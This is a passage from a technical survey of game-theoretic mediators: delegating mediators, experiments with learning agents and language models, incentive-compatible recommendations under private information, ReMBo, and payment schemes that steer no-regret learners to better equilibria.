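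A simple calculation suggests why adding actions hurts. Suppose one of two players has delegated and each has k actions. The punishing mediator picks the member's action that is worst for the outsider. Since the payoffs are independent, the member gets 1/2 on average, but it would have averaged k/(k + 1) with its best reply. The expected loss from delegating alone is therefore about 0.17 with two actions and 0.41 with ten. Adding players hurts because the mediator stops punishing only when everyone delegates at once. If each agent delegates half the time, this happens in one round in 4 with two agents and one in 32 with five.

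In the matching game, each agent points at another, and two agents get a reward if they point at each other. The Pareto mediator pairs up members (agents who delegate) who have no match. The punishing mediator breaks up any match between a member and a non-member. Welfare was much higher with the Pareto mediator than with the punishing mediator or no mediator, and the gap grew with the number of agents. If ten agents point at random, each has a one in nine chance of a match, so they have much to gain from coordination. Agents also can't free-ride, because a non-member gains nothing when two members are matched.

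### When the mediator is wrong about what agents want

The restaurant experiment tested what happens when the mediator doesn't know the agents' payoffs. McAleer and colleagues took Yelp reviews of Massachusetts restaurants, kept the users who had written at least five, and built a simple recommender system to predict how much each user would like each restaurant. They used 300 restaurants with between 1 and 10 places each. If too many agents booked the same restaurant, its places went to a random selection of them.

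An agent's true payoff from a restaurant was the predicted rating plus α times a private taste, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The mediator knew only the predicted rating. The Pareto mediator assigned the free places to its members to maximise their predicted ratings, and never sent a member to a restaurant with a lower predicted rating than the one the member had chosen. For comparison, a central planner assigned all agents, who could not refuse.

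With α = 0, the predictions were exactly right, and the Pareto mediator did nearly as well as the planner. With α = 2, private tastes outweighed the predictions, so the planner often sent agents to restaurants they didn't want. The Pareto mediator then did much better than the planner, and welfare was still higher than with the punishing mediator or no mediator.

The constraint alone cannot explain this result, because the mediator uses its own predictions to check whether the constraint is met. A member can be worse off than if it had chosen for itself, even when the mediator predicts that it will be better off. The agents are protected because they can stop delegating. McAleer and colleagues report that agents do stay out when the mediator lacks their true payoffs. This is a strong argument for making a mediator voluntary even when the designer cares only about total welfare. But the experiment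 covered only perfect predictions and very poor ones, so it doesn't show how inaccurate predictions must be before voluntary delegation becomes the better choice.

### Cleanup

The last experiment used Cleanup, a standard game in which two agents move around a grid and collect apples for a reward. Waste builds up in a river and slows the growth of apples, so someone has to spend time cleaning. Agents can also fire a beam that lowers the other's reward. At the first time step, each agent could delegate to a mediator for the whole episode. The agents were still learning, but McAleer and colleagues had trained the mediators' policies beforehand.

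The agents learned to delegate to the Pareto mediator every time, and both the average reward and the lower of the two agents' rewards rose well above their levels without a mediator. They never learned to delegate to the punishing mediator. When one agent tried it, the other usually had not delegated, and both got low rewards. With the punishing mediator, the average reward was about the same as without a mediator, but the lower reward was much worse.

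The experiment strongly favours the Pareto mediator, but it didn't use the Pareto constraint. Both mediators used a joint policy trained to maximise the sum of the two rewards, with no minimum reward for either agent. They differed only when one agent delegated alone. The Pareto mediator then let both agents play for themselves, while the punishing mediator tried to minimise the outsider's reward. The experiment therefore shows that punishment discourages learners from delegating. It doesn't test free-riding on a coalition, because with two agents there is no coalition until both have joined.

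### Language models as the agents

Tewolde and colleagues (2026) say their study is the first to test delegating mediators with language models. The agents could read the mediator's rule instead of having to discover it. Every possible combination of the six models played each game three times. The prompts used neutral labels instead of names such as "cooperate", to make it harder for the models to recite a known answer.

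The improvement varied a good deal between games. On the scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates, the average payoffs were:

| | No mediator | With a mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.67 |
| Public goods game, three players | 0.03 | 0.47 |

The public goods game is the only one of the four games with a third player who can free-ride on a pair. GPT-5.2, one of the stronger models, was among those whose proposals were likely to fail there. A sound rule for this game has to withhold the members' contributions when the coalition is incomplete. This requirement is easy to overlook because, with a multiplier of 1.5, the members neither gain nor lose by withholding.

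Group size probably contributed too. Only 8 of every 27 groups of three contained neither GPT-4o nor Qwen3-30B, the two models that often failed to delegate, compared with 4 of every 9 pairs. Voting also differed. In the other three games, at least one proposal won unanimous approval 70–90% of the time, but the public goods game fell outside this range.

GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was the best choice but still randomised to "stay unpredictable". Such mistakes could benefit other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 2.08 in the prisoner's dilemma with a mediator, where mutual cooperation gives each player 2. It could average more than 2 only if some of its partners cooperated while it, or the mediator acting for it, defected.

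The models did not cooperate out of goodwill. All except GPT-4o nearly always defected without a mediator. When a mediator was available, the reasoning they wrote before deciding was mostly about their own payoff and what would be an equilibrium. The results are therefore good evidence that the mediator's incentives work on agents that understand them, at least in one-shot games with two or three players.

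### The coalition's welfare or everyone's

The Pareto mediator, like the naive Markov mediator, ignores the welfare of agents outside the coalition. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation between some agents, such as collusion, can reduce the welfare of all. Suppose two sellers can gain 1 each by fixing prices, at a cost of 5 to their customers. If both sellers delegate, the Pareto mediator will fix the prices.

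A mediator that maximises everyone's welfare, including that of agents who don't delegate, can exploit its own members. In the public goods game with ten agents and a multiplier of 2, each contribution lowers the contributor's payoff by 0.8 and raises total welfare by 1. The mediator would therefore contribute even for a lone member, who would soon stop delegating.

A designer could instead maximise everyone's welfare and keep the Pareto constraint for the members. This mediator would not fix the sellers' prices or contribute for a lone member, but it would still let a third player free-ride on a pair. To deter free-riders, a mediator has to give outsiders less than it could, which conflicts with maximising their welfare. Ivanov and colleagues' encouragement constraint has this effect.

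The conflict is less serious if the mediator distinguishes between outsiders who could have joined and those who could not. The free-rider can avoid its loss by delegating, but the customers cannot join the sellers' coalition, so it seems reasonable to withhold benefits from the free-rider and to count the customers' losses in full.

### The sum or a fairer measure

Even when everyone delegates, the largest sum may come at one agent's expense. In Ivanov and colleagues' sacrifice game, the highest total leaves the second player with nothing, and the participation constraint secures it only what it could get alone. Other measures of welfare divide the gains differently. A mediator that can mix mutual cooperation and sacrifice in any proportion would choose these expected payoffs:

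| What the mediator maximises | First player | Second player | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, with the participation constraint | 3.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Product of the two payoffs | 2.5 | 1.67 | 4.17 |
| Lower of the two payoffs | 2 | 2 | 4 |

In this game, complete equality gives a sum about 11% below the highest achievable. The Pareto mediator would also give each player 2 if both submitted "defect", because it picks a single joint action and mutual cooperation is the best one that gives both at least 1.

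The fairer measures also give the second player a reason to delegate, whereas the constrained sum leaves it indifferent. But a mediator with a fairness objective still needs a participation constraint, because an agent that can earn 3 on its own will not join a coalition that gives everyone 2.

The choice of measure also depends on what the payoffs mean. Doubling one agent's payoffs can change which outcome has the highest sum, even though only the units have changed, but it doesn't change which has the highest product. However, adding the same amount to every payoff can change which outcome has the highest product, and the product makes little sense when payoffs can be negative.

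Kiremitci and Sayin (2026), in *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks*, show that one learning method can serve either objective. Their agents have no mediator. They try out joint actions and signal to each other whether they are content. An agent whose action is close to its best reply signals contentment with probability

ξ^(C − g(u))

where u is its payoff, ξ is a number between 0 and 1, and C is at least as large as any value of g(u). Agents for whom another action would be clearly better never signal contentment. Since the agents signal independently, their probabilities multiply, and the exponents add up. All the agents are therefore most likely to be content at the equilibrium with the highest total of g(u). Setting g(u) = u maximises the sum of payoffs, and setting g(u) = log u maximises their product, an objective known as proportional fairness.

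Kiremitci and Sayin tested both versions on one random game with seven agents and three actions each. Three of its 2,187 joint actions were equilibria, but the joint action with the highest welfare was not one of them. In 50 runs, the agents came close to the best equilibrium under each measure, though each run lasted 250 million rounds. The experiment compares each version only with its own target, so it doesn't show how much lower the sum is when agents aim for the product. There was also no mediator to change the game, so the agents were limited to the three existing equilibria.

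*Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tests a mediator that picks leaders to raise the lowest return. In its version of the prisoner's dilemma, the follower copies the leader. Per step, a leader that cooperates gets 2 and its follower gets 1, while a leader that defects gets 3 and its follower gets −2. Over four steps with two players, a permanent leader that always defects gets 12 and its follower gets −8. If the players take turns leading, their returns are equal, at 2 each if both defect when they lead and 6 each if both cooperate.

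The mediator therefore has to induce cooperation as well as share out the leadership, and it does so by considering agents' past returns when it picks the next leader. It came close to the fairest possible result in this game and reached it in a version of Chicken, with both two and four players. It did better than a fixed leader, strict alternation or a vote among the agents. A simpler mediator that picked the fairest leader at each step, without rewarding past behaviour, gave erratic results because leaders kept switching between fair and selfish actions.

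In all the two-player games, the fair actions also gave the highest total payoff, so these experiments don't show how much total welfare a mediator might give up to be fair. In the version of Chicken, for example, the fair action gives each player 6, for a total of 12, while the selfish one gives one player 7 and the other 2, for a total of 9. The agents also couldn't refuse the mediator's choice of leader, so the experiments don't show whether an agent that benefits from unfairness would agree to a fair mediator.

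## Mediators that only recommend, when agents hold private information

In the examples so far, a mediator that recommended actions knew what every player wanted. A routing app usually doesn't, so it has to ask drivers where they are going, and a driver may lie if a false answer leads to a better route. Game theorists call a player's private information about its own payoffs its type.

### Honesty and obedience together

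Roger Myerson analysed mediators for games with private information in *Optimal coordination mechanisms in generalized principal-agent problems* (1982). The mediator asks each player for its type, draws a joint action from a distribution that depends on all the reports, and privately recommends to each player its own part. Each player can lie about its type, ignore the recommendation, or both.

By the revelation principle, letting the players exchange more elaborate messages with the mediator would not help. Suppose some complicated system of messages has an equilibrium. A mediator can instead ask players for their types, work out which messages players of those types would have sent, and tell each player the action it would then have taken. Any player who could gain by lying to this mediator or disobeying it could also have gained by deviating under the original system. In a lecture on the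 Nobel Prize website (2018), Myerson credits the principle to five papers from 1977 to 1981, one of them his own.

Let θᵢ be player i's true type, θ′ᵢ any type it might report, and f any rule that turns the recommendations it hears into actions. The mediator is incentive compatible if, for every player and every choice of θᵢ, θ′ᵢ and f,

E[uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ; θᵢ) if i reports θᵢ] ≥ E[uᵢ(f(aᵢ), a₋ᵢ; θᵢ) if i reports θ′ᵢ]

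The expectations are taken over the other players' types and the mediator's random draw, assuming the others are honest and obedient. The condition reduces to the obedience condition of correlated equilibrium when θ′ᵢ equals θᵢ, and to a condition for honesty alone when f leaves every recommendation unchanged. A mediator can meet both and still violate the full condition, because a player may gain by lying to obtain a more informative recommendation and then disobeying it.

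*Robust Mediators in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with two players who each go to the beach or the mountain. The first player doesn't care where anyone goes. The second gets 0.5 for going to the beach. It also gets 1 for being in the same place as the first player if it is social, or in the other place if it is antisocial.

The mediator tosses a coin to choose the first player's destination. It sends the second player to the beach if that player reports being social, and to wherever the first player isn't if it reports being antisocial. A social player then has these options:

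| Report | Action | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Social | Obey | 1 |
| Social | Go to the mountain instead | 0.5 |
| Antisocial | Obey | 0.25 |
| Antisocial | Do the opposite of the recommendation | 1.25 |

The player loses 0.75 if it only lies and 0.5 if it only disobeys, but gains 0.25 if it does both. By claiming to be antisocial, it learns where the other player is going and can then follow.

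In this game a better mediator is easy to find. It always recommends the beach to the second player, and recommends it to the first only if the second reports being social. An honest player then gets 1.5, the most it could get. Finding the best mediator is much harder when there are many players with conflicting interests.

### How hard the best advice is to find

A linear programme is again enough for a small game. There are very many possible rules f, but a player who disobeys can choose its best reply to each recommendation separately, so one extra variable for each combination of player, type, report and recommendation covers all the rules.

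The problem is again the programme's size. With n players who each have m types and k actions, the mediator's distribution has (mk)ⁿ entries. With two types and two actions each, that is about a million entries for 10 players and about a trillion for 20.

Many large games have a much shorter description. To describe a congestion game, for example, a designer only has to list the routes and the delay on each road for each number of cars. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*, showed how to find a correlated equilibrium of such games in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the description's length. Their method covers congestion games, scheduling games and several other classes.

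However, the correlated equilibrium it finds is not necessarily a good one. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden also showed that finding the one with the highest welfare is NP-hard in many compactly described games, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do this for those games unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Private types cannot make the general problem easier, because a game without them is the special case in which each player has one type.

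Settling for less than optimal welfare doesn't make the problem tractable in general. According to *Finding any nontrivial coarse correlated equilibrium is hard* (Barman and Ligett, 2015), it is NP-hard to find even a coarse correlated equilibrium whose welfare is strictly better than the worst possible. The same holds for approximate equilibria.

These results are about the hardest games in each class. Barman and Ligett also give an efficient algorithm that comes close to the best welfare in aggregative games, where a player's payoff depends only on its own action and a simple summary of everyone's actions. Jiang and Leyton-Brown, in *A General Framework for Computing Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Compact Games*, give a broader condition under which the exact optimum can be computed efficiently. So a designer should check the game's structure before giving up on computing the best advice.

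### A mediator that remembers

An extensive-form game is a tree that shows every possible course of play and specifies what each player knows at each move. The mediator can talk to the players before every move, so what it remembers matters.

Zhang and Sandholm (2022), in *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games*, compare two kinds of mediator. One remembers every conversation. The other, when it advises a player, can use only what has passed between the two of them. The usual versions of correlated equilibrium for extensive-form games correspond to the forgetful mediator, and finding its best advice is NP-hard. For the mediator that remembers everything, Zhang and Sandholm found a polynomial-time algorithm:

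1. Add the mediator to the tree. Before each move, the player reports what it knows, the mediator recommends an action, and the player acts.
2. Leave out every branch in which two or more players have lied or disobeyed. Equilibrium only requires that no player gains by deviating alone, and this keeps the larger tree to roughly the square of the original size.
3. Solve a linear programme for the mediator's strategy that maximises welfare, subject to the condition that no player gains by deviating from honesty and obedience.

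The forgetful mediator is harder to optimise because it must coordinate its advice to different players without remembering what it told the others. Zhang and Sandholm argue that in many proposed uses of correlated equilibrium the mediator could remember, so optimising a forgetful one is often the wrong problem to solve. This seems right for a routing app or a ride-sharing company, which keeps records anyway.

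When players can prove part of what they know, for example by showing a receipt, the algorithm needs an extra condition. A player who can pretend to be in some situation must also be able to send every message that a player really in that situation could send. Suppose a driver on a short trip can pass for one on a medium trip, who can pass for one on a long trip. The first driver must then also be able to pass for one on a long trip. If this condition fails, the algorithm still finds the best mediator that asks for the truth, but a more complicated exchange of messages might do better.

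Monderer and Tennenholtz's delegating mediator belongs to the same family. Players decide at the start whether to take part, and those who do must be honest and obedient throughout. Even with this choice at the start, finding an optimal equilibrium can still be hard if the mediator is forgetful. *Computing Optimal Ex Ante Correlated Equilibria in Two-Player Sequential Games* (Celli, Coniglio and Gatti, 2019) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for two players without chance events, but proves the general problem NP-hard.

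All these running times depend on the size of the tree, which grows exponentially with the length of the game. Twenty moves with three options each lead to about 3.5 billion endings. The tree for a Markov game with hundreds of time steps is far too large for these algorithms.

### Why no-regret learners miss the best equilibrium

No-regret learners approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria, and learners that minimise a stricter form of regret approach the set of correlated equilibria, but neither kind necessarily reaches the best equilibrium. In the earlier game, two players get 10 each for matching on one option and 5 each for matching on the other. A player does better with the worse option if it expects its partner to choose the better one less than a third of the time. Learners who start with such expectations can settle on the worse option and have no regret.

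Regret measures only how much more a player could have earned by changing its own actions, so it leaves out gains that require both players to change. Computational hardness is another obstacle, because if simple learning rules always led quickly to the best equilibrium, anyone could quickly solve the NP-hard problems above by simulating the learners.

Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games*, get round the first problem by adding a mediator that does learn to raise welfare. It plays against one opponent, the deviator, which looks for profitable lies and disobedience. The mediator's payoff is

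W − λ Σ gᵢ

where W is welfare if everyone is honest and obedient, gᵢ is what the deviator gains on behalf of player i, and λ is a fixed weight. The deviator receives the opposite payoff, so this is a two-player zero-sum game. In such games the average strategies of no-regret learners do approach an optimal solution. Zhang and colleagues prove that the mediator's average strategy approaches the best equilibrium, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds. A variant guarantees this for the latest strategy too, but more slowly.

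A fixed weight works here, although it failed in Ivanov and colleagues' sacrifice game, because the deviator can always choose to do nothing. The penalty is therefore never negative, and the mediator gets no reward for making obedience more attractive than it has to be. In the sacrifice game, let p be the probability that the mediator chooses sacrifice over mutual cooperation. Welfare is 4 + p, and the second player gains 2p − 1 by leaving if p is above 0.5. The mediator would then maximise

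4 + p − λ · max(0, 2p − 1)

For any λ above 0.5, the maximum is at p = 0.5, which is the right mix.

In other games the necessary weight can be very large, and the rewards then vary too widely for deep reinforcement learning to solve the game precisely enough. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer a second version, in which the mediator tries to reach a target level of welfare. The deviator either challenges the claim that welfare reaches the target or deviates on behalf of a player. If the original payoffs lie between 0 and 1, all rewards in this game lie between −2 and 2. The program raises the target if the mediator can meet it and lowers it otherwise. Each round halves the range of possible targets, so the program needs about seven rounds to locate the best welfare to within 1% of the original range.

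Zhang and colleagues tested the first version on 23 standard games, with a limit of one hour per run. It was often more than ten times as fast as linear programming. Games in which players can lie to a mediator that remembers were the hardest case, and they matter most here. The largest game solved in that case had 27,622 positions. All six games with more than 250,000 positions ran out of time, although five of them finished when players could prove what they knew.

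The second version, combined with deep reinforcement learning, designed an auction with two bidders and four rounds, which was too large for the exact methods. The auction's revenue was about 1.1, while no second-price auction earned more than 1. The mediator here maximised the seller's revenue rather than welfare. The deviator also exists only within the computation. The method produces good advice for players who will follow it, but doesn't show that players who are still learning would follow it.

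### When no single report matters much

Lying to the mediator can benefit a player even in a game with thousands of players, where each player's actions have little effect on the others. A mediator that computes an equilibrium of the reported game may switch to a completely different equilibrium when one report changes. For example, one driver who reports a false destination could change the routes recommended across a whole city.

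Kearns and colleagues, following a 2014 paper by four of the five, prevent this by limiting each player's influence on the advice that others receive. Their condition, joint differential privacy, is that for every player i, any two reports θᵢ and θ′ᵢ, and any set B of recommendations to the other players,

P(B if i reports θᵢ) ≤ e^ε · P(B if i reports θ′ᵢ) + δ

With ε = 0.05 and a negligible δ, a player can raise the probability of any outcome for the other players by at most about 5%. The player's own recommendation can depend on its report as much as necessary, since a driver, for example, needs a route to their own destination.

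Now suppose that the recommendations also form an approximate Nash equilibrium, so that nobody can gain more than η by disobeying. If payoffs lie between 0 and U, a player who lies and disobeys gains at most

η + U(ε + δ + β)

where β is the probability that the mediator fails to find such an equilibrium. The lie hardly changes what the others do, and an honest player's recommendation is already close to the best reply to that. With η = 0.02, ε = 0.05, U = 1 and negligible δ and β, the most a player can gain is about 0.07. This holds whatever types the others have, so the mediator doesn't need to know how likely each type is.

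The argument would fail for a correlated equilibrium. In the beach example, the first player's recommendation is a coin toss whatever the second reports, so the mediator protects privacy perfectly. The second player still gains by lying, because the lie makes their own recommendation more informative. Kearns and colleagues can find approximate correlated equilibria in any large game, but only by assuming that players can stay out but cannot lie. That assumption could hold in an organ exchange, for example, where the mediator might check blood types.

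The result for congestion games doesn't need this assumption. The mediator simulates drivers who take turns switching to a better route, and stops when none of them can gain much by switching. The simulated drivers choose routes using counts of the cars on each road, and the mediator adds random noise to these counts. A driver's report can affect the other drivers only through the counts, and the noise hides most of its effect.

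The guarantee improves slowly as the number of drivers, n, grows. If each driver's effect on the others is inversely proportional to n, the possible gain from lying shrinks roughly as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes about 16 times as many drivers.

Exact honesty can be impossible even when each player has very little effect on the others. Suppose the first player cares almost entirely about going to its favourite place but would slightly rather be alone there, while the second would slightly rather be with the first. In the only equilibrium, the first player goes to its favourite place and the second goes there too. The first player can gain a little by telling the mediator the wrong place, so that the mediator sends the second player there.

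Having many agents also doesn't help select a good equilibrium, because the mediator is guaranteed only to find some equilibrium. The only guarantee about welfare is then Roughgarden's, which is partial.

### ReMBo, a recommender trained by simulation

The methods above start from a written description of the game, but in a Markov game the designer may have only a simulator. For this case, *Learning Recommender Mechanisms for Bayesian Stochastic Games* (Guresti, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2025) presents ReMBo, a method for training a neural network to give the advice.

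A Bayesian stochastic game is a Markov game in which each agent's rewards also depend on its private type. At the start, all the agents report their types, and ReMBo returns a complete policy for each of them. It then plays no further part, whereas Zhang and Sandholm's mediator exchanges messages with the players throughout the game.

Guresti and colleagues restrict the recommended policies to those that are public, deterministic, and based only on the current state and the reported types, not on past moves.

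Let M(θ) be the policies that ReMBo recommends when the agents report the types θ, and let Uᵢ be agent i's expected return. The aim is to maximise expected welfare,

E[Σ Uᵢ(M(θ), θᵢ)]

subject to two constraints for every agent. The first limits what an agent can gain by lying, disobeying or both:

E[max Uᵢ(π′ᵢ, M₋ᵢ(θ′ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ) − Uᵢ(M(θ), θᵢ)] ≤ ε₁

where the maximum is over every false report θ′ᵢ and every policy π′ᵢ that the agent could follow instead. The second is a participation constraint:

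E[max Uᵢ(π′ᵢ, N₋ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ) − Uᵢ(M(θ), θᵢ)] ≤ ε₂

where N₋ᵢ is the set of policies that ReMBo recommends to the others when agent i doesn't report, and the maximum is over π′ᵢ alone.

Both constraints compare the recommendation with the agent's best alternative, so they test for equilibrium better than Ivanov and colleagues' constraints do. The first is stricter than necessary in one respect, because it takes the maximum inside the expectation, as if an agent could choose its lie after learning everyone else's type.

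The participation constraint averages over an agent's types, so it can hold even when some types would do better by staying out. If two types are equally likely, and one gains 1 by staying out while the other loses 1, the average gain is zero and the constraint holds. But an agent that knows it is the first type would still stay out.

### Training against simulated liars

ReMBo's training is bi-level, meaning that one learning problem contains others. The outer problem is to find recommendations with high welfare. The inner problems are to find every agent's best lie and best way of disobeying for each set of recommendations. Solving the inner problems from scratch after each small change to the network would take far too long.

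Guresti and colleagues therefore train further networks alongside the mechanism to estimate what deviating would earn. For agent i, Qᵢ estimates the return from taking action aᵢ in state s and playing as well as possible afterwards, given the policies that the others receive after a particular report. Vᵢ estimates the return from honesty and obedience. The loss for lying and disobeying is

Σ max(0, Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, M₋ᵢ(θ′ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ) − Vᵢ(s, M(θ), θᵢ))

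summed over all reports and actions and averaged over starting states. It is zero only if the networks find no profitable deviation. The loss for staying out has the same form, with N₋ᵢ in place of M₋ᵢ. Because it counts only gains, one type's loss cannot offset another's gain, so the training target is stricter than the formal participation constraint.

The network minimises a weighted sum of these two losses and an ordinary reinforcement-learning loss for welfare. In the experiments, the two incentive losses had weights between 20 and 100, while the welfare loss had a weight of 1. Choosing among a few actions isn't a smooth operation, so the program uses a standard approximation (the straight-through Gumbel-softmax) to estimate how a small change in the network would change the losses. All the networks learn from one shared store of simulated experience.

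### Results in five games

Guresti and colleagues tested ReMBo on repeated versions of Chicken and the stag hunt, and on three traffic games. In the lane-changing game, 15 or 30 drivers enter a road in groups, choose between a fast and a slow lane, and have two chances to switch. Their destinations are private. The other two traffic games are congestion games with ten drivers each. In one, all the drivers start at the same place and have three possible destinations. In the other, both start and destination vary.

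They compared ReMBo with three standard methods that ignore incentives and train all agents to maximise total reward. They built ReMBo on each of these methods in turn, so each comparison shows the effect of adding the incentive losses.

In the two repeated matrix games, welfare was generally somewhat lower with ReMBo than with the standard methods, but agents had less to gain by lying, disobeying or staying out. The difference was largest in Chicken, where agents could gain several times as much by lying and disobeying under the standard methods as under ReMBo.

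Part of the loss of welfare in Chicken was unavoidable. A driver's payoff in each round depends on its own type as follows:

| Own move | Other's move | Risk-averse driver | Risk-taking driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | Yield | 2 | 1 |
| Yield | Go | 1 | 0 |
| Go | Yield | 3 | 3 |
| Go | Go | 0 | 1 |

A risk-taking driver does better by going, whatever the other driver does. If both drivers are risk-taking, total payoff is highest, at 3, when one yields, but the driver told to yield would disobey. The only recommendation both would follow is for both to go, which gives a total of 2. For every other pair of types, a recommendation that both drivers would follow reaches the maximum of 4. If the types are equally likely, the need for obedience therefore reduces average welfare from 3.75 to 3.5 per round.

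ReMBo again had better incentive results in the traffic games, though one of the standard methods eventually came close to it in the lane-changing game. More surprisingly, ReMBo often learned faster and reached higher welfare than the method it was built on, although the welfare results in the congestion games were mixed.

Constraints cannot raise the highest possible welfare, so where ReMBo did better, the standard method must have failed to reach its own optimum. Guresti and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the simulated deviations add to the shared store experiences that a purely cooperative learner would rarely have. The result is useful to anyone training such a system, but it doesn't mean that advice can be kept honest without any loss of welfare.

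The incentive measurements are also less certain in the traffic games than in the matrix games, where Guresti and colleagues checked every possible deviation exactly. In the traffic games, they estimated the gains from deviating with trained networks, so the measurements would leave out any profitable deviation that the networks missed.

### What ReMBo cannot guarantee

With fixed weights, ReMBo trades incentives off against welfare, and nothing limits how much an agent can still gain by lying. A designer can measure the remaining incentive to lie only after training. Heavier weights don't always solve this, because some games have no suitable mechanism of ReMBo's kind.

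Chicken is one of them. Drivers obey exactly only if a risk-averse driver yields to a risk-taking one and exactly one of two risk-averse drivers yields. The risk-averse driver that yields to another gets 1, but it could get 3 by claiming to be risk-taking, because ReMBo would then recommend that the other driver yield. So at least one driver always has a profitable lie or a reason to disobey.

A mediator that kept its recommendations private could avoid this. Suppose it tosses a coin to decide which of two risk-averse drivers yields, and tells each driver only its own move. If the types are equally likely, an honest risk-averse driver expects a payoff of 1.5. A risk-averse driver that claims to be risk-taking is always told to go and can't tell which type it is facing. It expects 1.5 whether it goes or yields, so it gains nothing by lying. Public recommendations are simpler, but they would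 let it go when the other driver was about to yield and yield when the other was about to go, for an average payoff of 2.

ReMBo also makes no payments, so it cannot achieve the extra welfare available when both drivers are risk-taking. One driver could yield in return for a payment of between 1 and 2 from the other, and neither would be worse off than if both went.

The participation constraint depends on punishing agents that stay out. Training pushes the other agents towards the policies that make staying out least attractive, which may also hurt the agents that carry them out. In traffic, for example, drivers might have to crowd a road they would rather avoid. Guresti and colleagues acknowledge that these agents may not want to carry out the punishment, but reply that the policies would exist as computer code, which is hard to change while the game is running. This is plausible for a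 self-driving car with locked software, but not for an agent that keeps learning or a person who can ignore the app.

ReMBo has recommendations only for cases where every agent reports or exactly one does not, so it would not cover a new routing app, which would have many non-users from the start. Guresti and colleagues' experiments also don't show whether agents would join, because no independent learners had to decide whether to report, obey or stay out.

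## Paying learners to reach a better equilibrium

No-regret learners can settle on a poor equilibrium even when the game has a better one. A mediator can make the better one attractive by paying the players while they are still learning. Once they reach it, they have no reason to leave, so the mediator can cut its payments to almost nothing.

### The stag hunt

In a stag hunt, two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can catch only together, and a hare, which either can catch alone. Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, use these payoffs:

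| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 1, 1 | 0, 0.7 |
| Hare | 0.7, 0 | 0.6, 0.6 |

The two hunters are in equilibrium if both hunt stag, with a welfare of 2, or if both hunt hare, with a welfare of 1.2. If the other hunter goes for the stag with probability q, hunting stag earns q on average and hunting hare earns 0.6 + 0.1q, so stag is better only if q is above 2/3. Learners who each start by hunting stag with probability 1/2 earn 0.5 from stag and 0.65 from hare, so both drift towards hare and settle there.

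### The steering problem

*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026) calls the mediator's task the steering problem. The players repeat a game for T rounds, with payoffs between 0 and 1. The mediator knows the game and wants to steer them to a particular Nash equilibrium in which no player randomises. It doesn't know how the players learn, but it knows that each player's total regret is at most R(T), which grows more slowly than T.

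In every round, the mediator sets a payment to each player for each possible outcome. It can't impose fines, so no payment is negative. The players add the payments to their payoffs from the game, and their regret is calculated from the total.

The mediator succeeds if two quantities approach zero as T grows. One is the average payment per round that each player receives. The other is the directness gap:

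Σ |share of rounds that end in z − probability of z under the target|, summed over all outcomes z

In a one-shot game, the directness gap is twice the share of rounds in which at least one player strays from the target.

Steering would be trivial if payments could stay high, because the mediator could buy any behaviour it wanted. Requiring payments to vanish restricts the mediator to outcomes that are already equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma used throughout, defecting earns 5 more than cooperating, so the mediator would have to pay each player at least 5 per round to keep both cooperating. It would spend at least 10 per round for a welfare gain of 4. A delegating mediator can achieve the same gain without payments.

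### How to make the target dominant

For one-shot games, Zhang and colleagues build on a 2004 result of Monderer and Tennenholtz. The mediator pays player i as follows:

- nothing, if i does not play its target action;
- a small bonus α, if everyone plays the target;
- 1 + α, if i plays its target action and somebody else does not.

The extra 1 compensates a player when others deviate from the target, so that its target action is better than any other by at least α whatever the others do. If the others all play the target, player i's target action is already at least as good as any other, because the target is an equilibrium, and the bonus makes it strictly better. If another player deviates, player i gets at least 1 + α from its target action and at most 1 from any other.

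With a bonus of 0.1, the stag hunt becomes:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 1.1, 1.1 | 1.1, 0.7 |
| Hare | 0.7, 1.1 | 0.6, 0.6 |

Stag is now better than hare by at least 0.4. The mediator pays nothing while both hunters choose hare, 1.1 to a hunter who hunts stag alone, and only the bonus once both hunt stag.

The size of the bonus involves a trade-off. Every time a player strays, its regret grows by at least α, so a smaller bonus is cheaper but lets the players stray more often. Let n be the number of players, and let

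ε = 4nR(T)/T

The factor of 4 allows for the wider range of payoffs that the payments create. The share of rounds in which anyone deviates is then at most ε/α, and the average payment is at most α + ε/α. Setting α = √ε limits both the average payment and the directness gap to 2√ε.

For two players with R(T) = √T, the limit is 2√(8/√T), which is about 0.57 after 10,000 rounds and 0.18 after a million. At least one player may stray in up to 28% of the first 10,000 rounds, or 9% of the first million. The limit is proportional to T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds, and reaching 0.01 would take about 100 billion rounds.

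These figures cover the hardest cases, in which a player may be indifferent between the target and something else. The stag hunt is easier because both hunting stag is a strict equilibrium. A hunter who switches to hare loses 0.3, so the compensation works without any bonus. Each round of hare then adds at least 0.3 to a hunter's regret. With the same regret limit, one or both hunters choose hare in at most 13% of the first 10,000 rounds and 1.3% of the first million. The average payment is at most about 0.07 over the first 10,000 rounds and 0.007 over the first million.

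### Why no fixed budget is enough

Even in the stag hunt, the limit on total payments grows from 667 per hunter after 10,000 rounds to 6,667 after a million. Zhang and colleagues prove that no mediator with a fixed total budget can steer all no-regret learners.

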